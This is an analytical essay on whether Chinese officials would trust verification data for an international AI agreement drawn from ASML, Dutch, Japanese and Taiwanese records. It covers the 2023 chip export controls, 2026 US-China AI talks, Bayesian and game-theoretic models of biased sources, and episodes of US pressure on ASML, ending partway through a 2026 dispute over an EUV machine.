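# Would China trust AI verification data from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and ASML?

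## The suppliers, their records and the 2023 export controls

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would require counting chips, because developers train and run the largest AI systems on many thousands of specialised processors. The parties would want to know which plants can make these processors, how many they make and where the processors go. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan already have many of these facts in their ordinary business records. They are called chokepoint firms because each supplies something chipmakers cannot readily get elsewhere. Their home governments are close to the United States, China's main rival in AI, so Chinese officials might treat any data from these records as American intelligence. No such agreement exists, and nobody has directly tested whether China would trust the data.

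In a hypothetical case, an agreement is in force and every party has declared its chip plants. Dutch officials notice an export file for four lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, with a delivery address that matches no declared plant. They send the file to the other parties, and Beijing has to decide how far to trust it. The file may be accurate. It may be accurate, but the Dutch may hold similar files about other countries that they did not send. Or the Dutch may have looked for it only because an American agency told them where to look, in which case the tip and the file amount to one report, not two. Much also depends on where the plant is, which the case leaves open for now.

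### What the suppliers make and what they record

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the pattern. ASML and Nikon of Japan both make DUV machines. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

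A sales file for one of these machines lists the model, the buyer, the date and the delivery address. Servicing adds to the file for years, because the machines need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. If a buyer secretly moves a machine, it will probably need a part at its new address eventually.

An analyst can work out a plant's maximum output from the number of machines it has. To use round figures for illustration, a machine that exposes 250 silicon wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time makes about 144,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If the chip design needs 30 such exposures per wafer, the four machines in the made-up case could process at most about 19,000 wafers a month. The plant might process far fewer, though, and it might be making phone chips rather than AI chips.

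Japanese suppliers' files would narrow this down a little. Tokyo Electron makes equipment that coats and etches wafers, Screen Holdings makes cleaning equipment, and Advantest makes the machines that test finished chips. Che noted in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China* that Japanese companies also dominate the market for high-end photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that coat a wafer before printing. Because a plant uses up photoresist with every wafer, monthly deliveries reflect its actual production, while a machine count shows only its capacity.

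Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which comes later in the supply chain, makes chips to other companies' designs, including most of the AI processors that the US company Nvidia sells. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed for each design, how many usable chips came out and which customer took them. No other source comes as close to giving an inspector a count of AI chips. But TSMC's records mostly stop at the customer. To learn which data centre installed the chips, an inspector would need information from Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud companies.

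Governments have a second, thinner set of files from export controls, the rules that require a licence before listed goods leave the country. Dutch exporters apply to Dutch Customs for a licence. Shipments to other European Union countries need no licence under the 2023 rules, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*. Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* reports that the Dutch ministry expected only 24 one-off applications and then 20 a year.

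Neither set of files covers a machine that China builds for itself. In 2023 CSIS judged that the DUV machines of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese maker, were more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a similar judgement of China's wider chip effort by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November 2026. He said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while they built their own supply chain, and that they were "probably many years behind". If China catches up, foreign suppliers' records will cover a shrinking share of what it can make.

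### The controls of 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US government, acting alone, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to CSIS, the equipment restrictions targeted Chinese production of logic chips at the 16-nanometre generation or better and of comparably advanced memory chips. Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to join the controls. US companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tool but not lithography, and Dutch and Japanese competitors might develop replacements for the American tools China could no longer buy. CSIS estimated that China would have needed decades to replace those tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

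Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington at the end of January 2023 for talks led by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Diplomat (2023) reported that a White House spokesman declined to say whether there was a deal on chip controls. *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates an agreement to 27 January, but some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle. The governments published no text. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the agreement included restrictions on advanced lithography machines and a promise that Dutch and Japanese companies would not fill the gaps the Americans had left.

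Each country then wrote its own rules. Japan's trade ministry issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover 23 types of equipment for printing, coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* interprets this statement as an attempt to make Chinese retaliation less likely. But an export to China needs an individual permit from the ministry, while 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, get a simpler procedure, according to Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). The second half of that headline means "with exports to China in mind".

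On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the Dutch rules in a letter to parliament that mentioned neither China nor the United States. The ministry published them on 30 June and they took effect on 1 September. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes them as "country-neutral" and gives national security as the reason. ASML explained in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would need a Dutch licence for every shipment of its NXT:2000i immersion DUV machine and later models. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019.

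Taiwan was not a party to the January understanding, though people often speak of a pact among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and ASML. Its government had separately and publicly said that it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product rule, on which Washington's control over Taiwanese chip production largely rests. Under this rule, a product made entirely outside the United States can still need a US licence if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American tools, including TSMC's. So when TSMC makes an AI processor above the US performance limits for a Chinese customer, the sale can require permission from the US Commerce Department, even though the chip never passes through the United States. The October 2022 rules widened the provision's reach over chips for China. Taiwanese companies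 with plants in China also depended on Washington for permission to keep buying American equipment for those plants, and they received one-year authorisations shortly after October 2022.

As a company, ASML signed no understanding between governments, but it must obey Dutch and US export laws. In October 2023 the United States extended its restrictions to some less advanced immersion machines that the Dutch rules did not yet cover, as ASML acknowledged in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). ASML also disclosed there that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for two newer models, which affected a small number of customers in China. For the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, ASML had to apply to the US government for export licences until September 2024. The Dutch government then extended its own licence requirement to those models, and ASML applied to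 it instead, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Under the US regulation cited in that statement, the United States claims authority over such machines if they contain US-made parts, unless the exporting country already controls them.

Reinette Klever, by then the Dutch trade minister, presented the 2024 change as her own decision "for reasons of security" in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). That may well be true, and Dutch governments have resisted other American demands. But a sceptical reader in Beijing would notice that the Dutch government took over the licensing of these two models by adopting a control the United States already had, and that for some months before that, applications to sell a Dutch machine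 to a Chinese plant went to the US government.

### Where US-China talks stand

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking regularly about AI, but not about verification. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue at their Beijing summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said in a statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade consultations.

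At the Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel. Two months later there was still no explanation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could limit even that.

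Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the plan as sharing methods of testing AI models and creating the direct alert channel. The meeting added little that an inspector could use. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in general terms for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither Bessent's account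 nor Xinhua's mentions verification or the counting of chips.

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counted AI chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left open. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

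The two governments also disagree about the proper forum. Trump used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance but remains willing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments have a dialogue and an agreed alert channel, but they have not agreed to limit AI. No international body exists to collect and judge evidence of compliance, although researchers have proposed several.

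### Three uses of the data

The location of the undeclared plant changes what Beijing needs from the Dutch file.

If the plant is in China, the central government probably knows about it already. Beijing would then learn from the file only how much foreigners can see, and the question would be whether China will accept a finding against itself. If officials in Beijing know that no such plant exists, they learn something about how reliable the Dutch are and will judge the next Dutch file accordingly. If a company or provincial government built the plant without telling the central government, Beijing might even welcome the file. Government licence records should be fairly detailed for this use, because China is not among the 42 countries and regions that get Japan's simpler procedure, and exports there need individual permits. Chinese officials could fairly complain that this detail comes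 from controls designed to hold their industry back.

If the plant is in the United States rather than China, Beijing is the side that badly wants to know the truth, and the evidence comes from an ally of the country under suspicion. Outright forgery is then a smaller worry than the ally withholding evidence. A Dutch statement that American companies have declared all their machines would be easy to make and hard for China to check. A Dutch file exposing an undeclared American plant would be fairly believable because releasing it would be awkward for The Hague. Licence records help less in this case, since Japan's simpler procedure for the United States presumably leaves less on file about each shipment. An inspector would therefore need the companies' own sales and service records, which cover American customers as fully as Chinese ones.

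The third possibility is a plant, or more likely a large data centre, in another country. Beijing and Washington may then both lack facts, and neither is formally accused, which would sometimes make supplier data easier to accept. But the owner of a data centre in Southeast Asia or the Gulf may be renting its processors to a Chinese or American company. The cloud operator holds the records that would identify the tenant, and ASML and TSMC cannot see them. China's interest in believing the supplier data would then depend on who the tenant was.

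## What makes a second source independent: the theory

Wherever the undeclared plant is, Washington will probably have an opinion about it before the Dutch file arrives. The file is useful to Beijing as a second source only if it adds something to that opinion. In the strict sense, a source is independent of Washington if its report is not based on American reports or shaped by American interests or pressure. A Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese report could fail to meet this standard in four ways.

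A second source could repeat American data. If a Dutch ministry declares that a plant exists because it has seen an American satellite photograph, the declaration gives Beijing no evidence beyond the photograph. The case is less clear when an American tip sends Dutch officials to their own files. A match is some evidence, because the files might not have supported the tip, but Beijing would never hear about the tips that failed.

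A government with its own data may also share Washington's interests. Japanese officials who regard China as a military threat could read an ambiguous delivery record as a violation without any prompting from Washington.

Pressure is different, because a source that yields to it would report something else if left alone. Washington can pressure ASML and TSMC because it claims jurisdiction over products made with American parts or tools. But pressure mostly affects what people report, not older records. A sales contract from 2021 is hard to alter years later, especially when the buyer has a copy.

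Finally, a source can bias the evidence by choosing which genuine documents to share. Checking those documents for forgery would not reveal the bias.

### Belief and acceptance

Here, "belief" means what Chinese officials privately think happened, and "acceptance" means what their government will publicly acknowledge and act on. A government may deny a finding it knows is right, or accept one it doubts because it wants to keep the agreement.

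When an accusation concerns a plant in China, Beijing usually knows already whether it is true, so its trust in the source makes little difference. The source's independence still matters because it affects whether other governments believe the accusation. If officials in Brazil and Indonesia believe the Dutch evidence, Beijing damages its standing with them by denying it. Denial would do little damage if they thought the evidence was American and the Dutch had merely endorsed it.

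The governments that need convincing are therefore often onlookers. *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson's study of how states handle secret evidence of cheating, gives an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. American officials might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the agency's board.

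When the suspect is the United States or a third country, Beijing does not know whether the charge is true, and the main problem is whether it will believe the data. Beijing would presumably find it easy to accept a charge against Washington in public. But if it cited Dutch records against the United States, it would find it harder to call Dutch records worthless later.

### Two reports about a third country

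Suppose the question is whether a data centre in a Gulf state holds more AI chips than its owner declared. Chinese officials initially think there is a 10 percent chance that it does. Any source that investigates will report a violation 80 percent of the time if there is one, and 20 percent of the time if there isn't. The numbers are invented, but they let us compare the different kinds of dependence.

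The force of a report depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the violation is real than if it is not. Here the ratio is 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a violation by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. If a second source looks independently and also reports a violation, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

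Suppose the first report is American and the second comes from an ally that copies it with probability 0.75 and otherwise investigates for itself. If the violation is real, the ally will agree with the American accusation with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.95. If there is no violation, it will still agree with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.80. The likelihood ratio of the ally's report therefore drops from 4 to about 1.19, and the report raises the probability of a violation from 31 percent to only 34.5 percent. About eight such allies, each deciding separately whether to copy, would add as much evidence as one source that always investigated for itself.

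If the ally instead contradicts the American report, it must have looked for itself, because an ally that copies cannot contradict. The ally looks for itself in a quarter of cases, so a contradiction has probability 0.25 × 0.2 if the violation is real and 0.25 × 0.8 if it is not. The 0.25 cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of one quarter, which exactly offsets the American report and returns the probability of a violation to 10 percent.

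| Chance that the ally copies | Probability of a violation if the ally agrees | Probability if the ally contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 10% |
| 25% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 32% | 10% |
| 100% | 31% | cannot happen |

Chinese officials who think the Dutch follow Washington three times out of four can reasonably give little weight to Dutch support for an American accusation, but they don't have that reason to dismiss a Dutch source that contradicts one, as ASML has done. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) draws a related point from a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, that advice is highly informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias.

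### When the United States is the suspect

The same calculation can be used to estimate how much Beijing loses if an ally withholds evidence of an American violation. Beijing again starts with a 10 percent suspicion, and the error rates are the same. If a candid source looked and reported nothing, the suspicion would fall to 2.7 percent, because such a source is four times as likely to report nothing when there is no violation as when there is one.

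Suppose instead that the ally suppresses half of its adverse reports. If there is a violation, the ally stays silent 60 percent of the time: it misses 20 percent of violations and suppresses its reports of another 40 percent. If there is no violation, it stays silent 90 percent of the time. Its silence now lowers the suspicion only to 6.9 percent. If the ally suppresses nine in ten adverse reports, its silence lowers the suspicion only to 9.4 percent, so Beijing learns almost nothing from it.

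An adverse report that does get released is still equally strong evidence, because the suppression has halved the true reports and the false alarms alike. The ratio is still 4, and the suspicion rises to 31 percent. In practice the ratio could be higher or lower, because the ally might not suppress both kinds equally. A nervous ally might double-check before embarrassing Washington, and release half of its true reports but only a tenth of its false alarms. One report would then raise the suspicion to 69 percent. Or Washington might lobby hardest against the accusations it knows to be true. If the ally then released a quarter of its true reports and three quarters of its false alarms, one report would raise the suspicion to only 13 percent.

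An ally's reassurance is weak evidence, which is a problem for an agreement that is working, because an inspectorate would mostly have compliance to report.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Nobody has measured how often a Dutch sales file would mislead an inspector, so the 80 and 20 percent are guesses. More seriously, the calculation assumes that two sources that don't copy each other make unrelated mistakes. A shell company that gives a false delivery address could fool both ASML's sales staff and an American intelligence agency without either copying the other. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than the 64 percent implies.

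How much a contradiction should count also depends on the source's motive. ASML makes money by selling machines, and finding that a customer cheated could cost it sales. If ASML hid half of the violations it found in its own checks, its denial of an American charge would lower the probability from 31 percent to 23, rather than to 10. An ally that understood this arithmetic could also stage a minor disagreement with Washington to gain credibility for later.

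Selection can also mislead when nobody suppresses anything. Suppose an official checks twenty delivery addresses in a country with nothing to hide, and each check has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one address looks suspicious is almost 99 percent. Beijing would need to know how many addresses the official had checked, as well as what the official found at the suspicious one.

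The two governments will also start with different estimates of how likely a violation is, so they could agree completely about the quality of the sources and still disagree about what happened. An American official who starts at 50 percent would reach 80 percent after one report and 94 percent after two independent ones. A Chinese official who starts at 5 percent would reach 17 percent after the first report and 46 percent after the second.

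*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves, roughly, that when two people start with different probabilities, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, towards the view he himself started with. This gives some hope that Washington and Beijing might both sincerely agree to exchange data, each expecting the data to vindicate it.

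### Biased advisers

In the arithmetic, the sources report by fixed habit, but in the formal literature on advice, they choose what to say by considering how the listener will act.

The founding paper is by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model a sender knows a number, such as a plant's output, and the receiver does not. The sender transmits a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects both of them. The sender would like the action to be somewhat different from the one the receiver would choose with full knowledge. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into bands and reveals only which band the true value is in. (Kono and Kandori found errors in the proof decades later, but in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* they confirmed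 the theorem and repaired the proof.)

A simple example shows why exact reports stop being credible. Suppose a plant's output could be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 wafers a month, with all values equally likely, and each side's losses grow with the square of the error. A Dutch analyst knows the true figure and wants Beijing to act as if it were 10,000 higher. If Beijing believed exact figures, the analyst would add 10,000. Beijing would learn to subtract it, and the analyst would then add more.

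The analyst can still credibly send one of two messages, "below 30,000" or "above 30,000". Beijing then assumes the middle of that band, 15,000 or 65,000. An analyst who knows the output is exactly 30,000 wants Beijing to act on 40,000, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by misreporting the band. Analysts who see lower or higher figures prefer to report the true band. Five bands are possible if the bias is only 2,000 wafers, but if it is 25,000 or more, nothing the analyst says is informative. As Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note, this kind of talk works on a single issue only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

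How far this applies depends on what the Dutch send. The model assumes that the sender gives up nothing by sending the message and that the receiver cannot check it. Those assumptions fit a summary such as "we assess that the plant makes 60,000 wafers a month", or an assurance that the Americans have declared everything. They fit a sales file much less well, because an inspector can compare it with serial numbers, payments and the buyer's copy.

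A different family of models better fits documents that a receiver can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces it to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. A receiver who knows that the source has a document will then tend to assume the worst if the source doesn't show it. This is particularly helpful for supplier data, because Beijing knows that ASML keeps a sales record for every machine, while it cannot know what an intelligence agency holds. If Beijing also knows roughly how many machines there are, it can notice when a sales record is missing, which it couldn't do with an intelligence report.

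### Consulting several advisers

If one biased adviser gives only a rough answer, China could ask a second. On a single issue, this helps less than one might expect. Suppose Washington and The Hague both want Beijing to overestimate a plant's output. Beijing could always believe the lower of their two figures. Neither would then gain by inflating its figure alone, because Beijing would believe the other's honest figure.

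*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) shows that such arrangements fail if each expert has even a tiny chance of making an honest mistake. The receiver must then treat any difference between the reports as a possible mistake, and an expert can exploit this. The rule of believing the lower figure also fails if the experts talk beforehand, since both can inflate their figures together and lose nothing. American and Dutch officials talk constantly, so they could do this.

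The result changes when two issues are at stake. Battaglini begins with the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which car makers argued about jobs and environmentalists argued about health. He proposes relying on each expert for the part of the question where that expert has no conflict of interest with the decision-maker.

Suppose an inspectorate wants to know how many chips a plant makes and how long the plant could run without Dutch engineers. Assume, for simplicity, that Washington wants the first figure to look high and has no stake in the second. ASML has no stake in the first but would overstate the second, because it wants inspectors to think that a ban on servicing would achieve little. The inspectorate can then rely on ASML for the first figure and on Washington for the second. More realistically, each has some stake in both figures, and the inspectorate can then rely on each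 for a combination of the two in which that source has no stake.

The method depends on the direction of the experts' biases, not their size. In the published version of the paper, Battaglini (2002) reports that full revelation is generally possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. But the method fails if both experts' biases lie along the same line. A Dutch government whose biases were simply a milder version of Washington's would therefore add nothing by this route. A company with its own commercial motives might add a good deal, unless Washington used its leverage to align those motives with its own.

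The result is easiest to obtain when the experts report privately or at the same time. If one expert sees the other's answer before reporting, Battaglini could guarantee full revelation only under a stricter condition, that the two experts' biases be at right angles. This is a reason to want the Dutch figure before the Dutch have read the American one.

Battaglini did not expect full revelation in practice. In his model, the experts see the truth, apart from rare mistakes, and the decision-maker knows which way each of them leans. ASML sees machines and TSMC sees wafers, but neither sees the whole supply chain. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows that when senders do not all have the same information, the receiver cannot learn the full truth even from an unlimited number of them. Kartik and colleagues found that additional senders can even leave the receiver worse off when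 senders lose something by disclosing verifiable information, because each has less reason to disclose if another might. For example, a Dutch company that risks losing customers by opening its files may well leave disclosure to the Japanese.

### Mediators and neutrality

Kydd argues that in one important situation a neutral party is the one nobody should believe, so a source with no leanings may not always be the best choice for China.

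His opening case is the Falklands crisis of 1982. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. The warning was true, but Galtieri answered that the British would not fight. He had some reason to ignore the warning, since Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to back down whether or not Britain would fight.

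In Kydd's model, one side must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent is willing to fight. A mediator has imperfect information about this. The first side offers more if the mediator says the opponent is resolute and less if the mediator says it is weak, and a larger offer lowers the risk of war. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say "resolute", so the first side learns nothing from hearing it. It can believe "resolute" only from a mediator who shares its interests enough that they would have said "weak" if that were true. Kydd thinks this is why Slobodan Milosevic listened to a Russian envoy in 1999 about the threat of a NATO invasion of Kosovo, though he notes that another scholar disputes both Russia's sympathy and the importance of the threat.

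In the model, a mediator advises on whether an opponent will fight and cannot prove what it says. An inspectorate would report on machines and chips, often with documents, so the result does not carry over directly. The mediator's incentive might, however, because officials whose jobs and reputations depend on an AI agreement surviving have a motive to report that all is well. China could discount their good news about American plants for that reason alone, even if it thought them impartial between the two countries.

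*A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, responds to Kydd by looking for reasons a mediator can be credible without being on the listener's side. One is that democratic governments risk more by deceiving people, because their press is more likely to find out. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all have a free press, which should make lying about chip machines risky. A free press protects less against withholding data, since a journalist has to know that a file exists before asking why nobody sent it.

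Kydd also explains that good mediators are rare because the ideal one favours the listener but knows a lot about the other side, and few do both. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions but made him useless to the Argentines. Supplier data has this problem in a strong form. TSMC knows how many AI processors American companies receive because those companies are its largest customers. A state that China would trust to expose American cheating, such as Russia, has no comparable records. Kydd mentions one exception, a mediator who agrees with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. A supplier that sided with Washington on security but wanted to keep selling to China would come fairly close.

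### Giving secret evidence to an international body

Carnegie and Carson start from the fact that states and companies often have proof of a violation and keep it to themselves, whereas the models of advice assume that a source is free to talk. Publishing intelligence shows the target how a state obtained it, and the target adapts. Publishing a company's prices, customers or production details helps its competitors. In 1978 the US government had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but it withheld them.

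Carnegie and Carson argue that publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details usually fails to persuade sceptics, because they need those details to look past the source's known bias. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipyards' input costs, saying competitors could use them. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a real trade secret or hiding evidence against itself. Beijing would have the same problem with a Dutch statement about a Chinese plant if the customer, model and address were blacked out.

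Their solution is an international organisation that receives the sensitive material in confidence, has its experts test it against other sources, and publishes the conclusion without the details. The organisation needs a secure system and a reputation for technical, unbiased judgement. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article on the nuclear part of this argument, gives evidence that confidentiality matters. It reports that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. These results do not show that accused governments believed the agency.

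Two assumptions fit this case well. Supplier records are commercially sensitive, so ASML and TSMC would want whoever receives them to keep them confidential. An inspectorate would also struggle to collect the records by itself, because, as Carnegie and Carson point out, an international organisation has no territory or laws with which to compel a company. It would probably depend on the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments to make their companies hand over the files, and the United States could put pressure on those governments when they decide what to send.

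The theory offers the least reassurance about selective disclosure. Carnegie and Carson assume that states will use the vault against rivals and withhold whatever would hurt themselves or their friends. Outsiders will rarely know what is missing. States can also be selective for reasons other than loyalty. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the same two scholars, argues that states enforcing the nuclear rules publicise violations selectively, partly because news of many violations can weaken the rules.

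Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can keep its reputation for fair analysis even when the evidence it receives is one-sided, because other states cannot see that it is. That seems doubtful for China, whose officials could suspect that files about American plants were being withheld without seeing them. The vault also requires what Carnegie and Carson call a "leap of faith", since member states must trust a judgement based on details they have not seen. An accused government would need the most trust, unless the procedures gave it some way to examine the evidence.

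## How far the suppliers and their governments follow Washington

In the worked example, an ally copied Washington three times out of four. Nobody can measure the real rate, but ASML and the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments have responded to American requests for years, and their record gives some idea of how they would behave as sources of verification data. Most of that record concerns sales rather than information, and a company that gives up an order because Washington objects might still refuse to falsify a delivery file.

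### American requests before 2026

In January 2020 Reuters described an American campaign, begun in 2018, to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, the Americans gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology, according to a former US official. Shortly afterwards his government decided not to renew ASML's export licence.

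This is the closest thing on record to the Dutch acting on American intelligence, and it shows that Washington uses intelligence to persuade The Hague. But the report apparently dealt with the consequences of a sale, which is a matter of judgement, rather than facts about a particular plant. Dutch officials may also have had their own worries about China, so it is unclear how much persuading they needed.

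Four years later, US officials approached ASML itself. The company still had Dutch licences to ship some of its best DUV machines to China until January 2024, when new Dutch restrictions took full effect. Koc and Jacobs, in *U.S. pressured Netherlands to block China-bound chip machinery*, reported that US officials asked ASML to halt some scheduled shipments immediately, and that it cancelled a limited number. Jake Sullivan had first telephoned the Dutch government, whose officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly.

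That last detail is the most worrying for an inspectorate, because a ministry that steps aside leaves the company with the best records to deal with Washington alone. Still, the account comes from anonymous sources, and the White House and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. ASML may also have thought American law left it little choice, since the US had extended its own restrictions to some of these machines in October 2023. Chinese officials can judge the story better than most outsiders, because ASML's Chinese customers know which of their orders it cancelled.

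### The "eyes and ears" allegation

In November 2025, the Bloomberg journalists Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc made a more serious allegation in a Dutch book about ASML, that the company had offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China. ASML's engineers would be well placed to do this because they service machines inside Chinese chip plants.

ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to such an offer to any government factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". The company added that it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

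ASML's denial that it offered to spy on its customers is weak evidence, because ASML would have had to deny it either way or soon lose its Chinese customers. But even if ASML did make the offer, that doesn't show it ever passed anything on. Beijing also shouldn't count the book and the story of the cancelled shipments as two independent reports of ASML's closeness to Washington, because Koc co-wrote both and may have used some of the same sources.

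If the allegation were true, sharing ASML's service logs with Washington would not make them less accurate, but it would make them less useful as a second source. An American accusation might have started from something an ASML engineer saw, so treating the logs as separate confirmation could count the same evidence twice. The same problem arises when an ally copies its information from the Americans.

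### Pax Silica

In June 2026 the Netherlands signed Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. The US State Department set it up in December 2025 with non-binding signatures from seven countries, including Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. The Netherlands took part from the start as a "non-signing partner". Taiwan had been invited and was reportedly joining summit sessions, but had not signed when the Dutch did.

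The supply-chain declaration is non-binding and doesn't oblige anyone to hand over licence files, so the signature is better evidence of common interests than of data sharing. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands.

He also had a tactical reason to sign. The Dutch government hoped that membership would convince the US Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). A Chinese analyst could therefore attribute the signature to shared aims or to pressure, and either explanation would probably be partly right.

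### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine

While the Dutch were preparing to sign, ASML was arguing with the US government about a matter of fact. This is the best available example of a supplier contradicting Washington.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings, one of them in April 2026, that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The Dutch government had blocked exports of these machines to China since 2019. Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June.

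By then ASML had answered with a paper for American officials, titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on it. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that customers had taken out of service, with none in China. It wrote that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. The machines are about as big as a school bus, weigh some 180 tonnes and need constant servicing.

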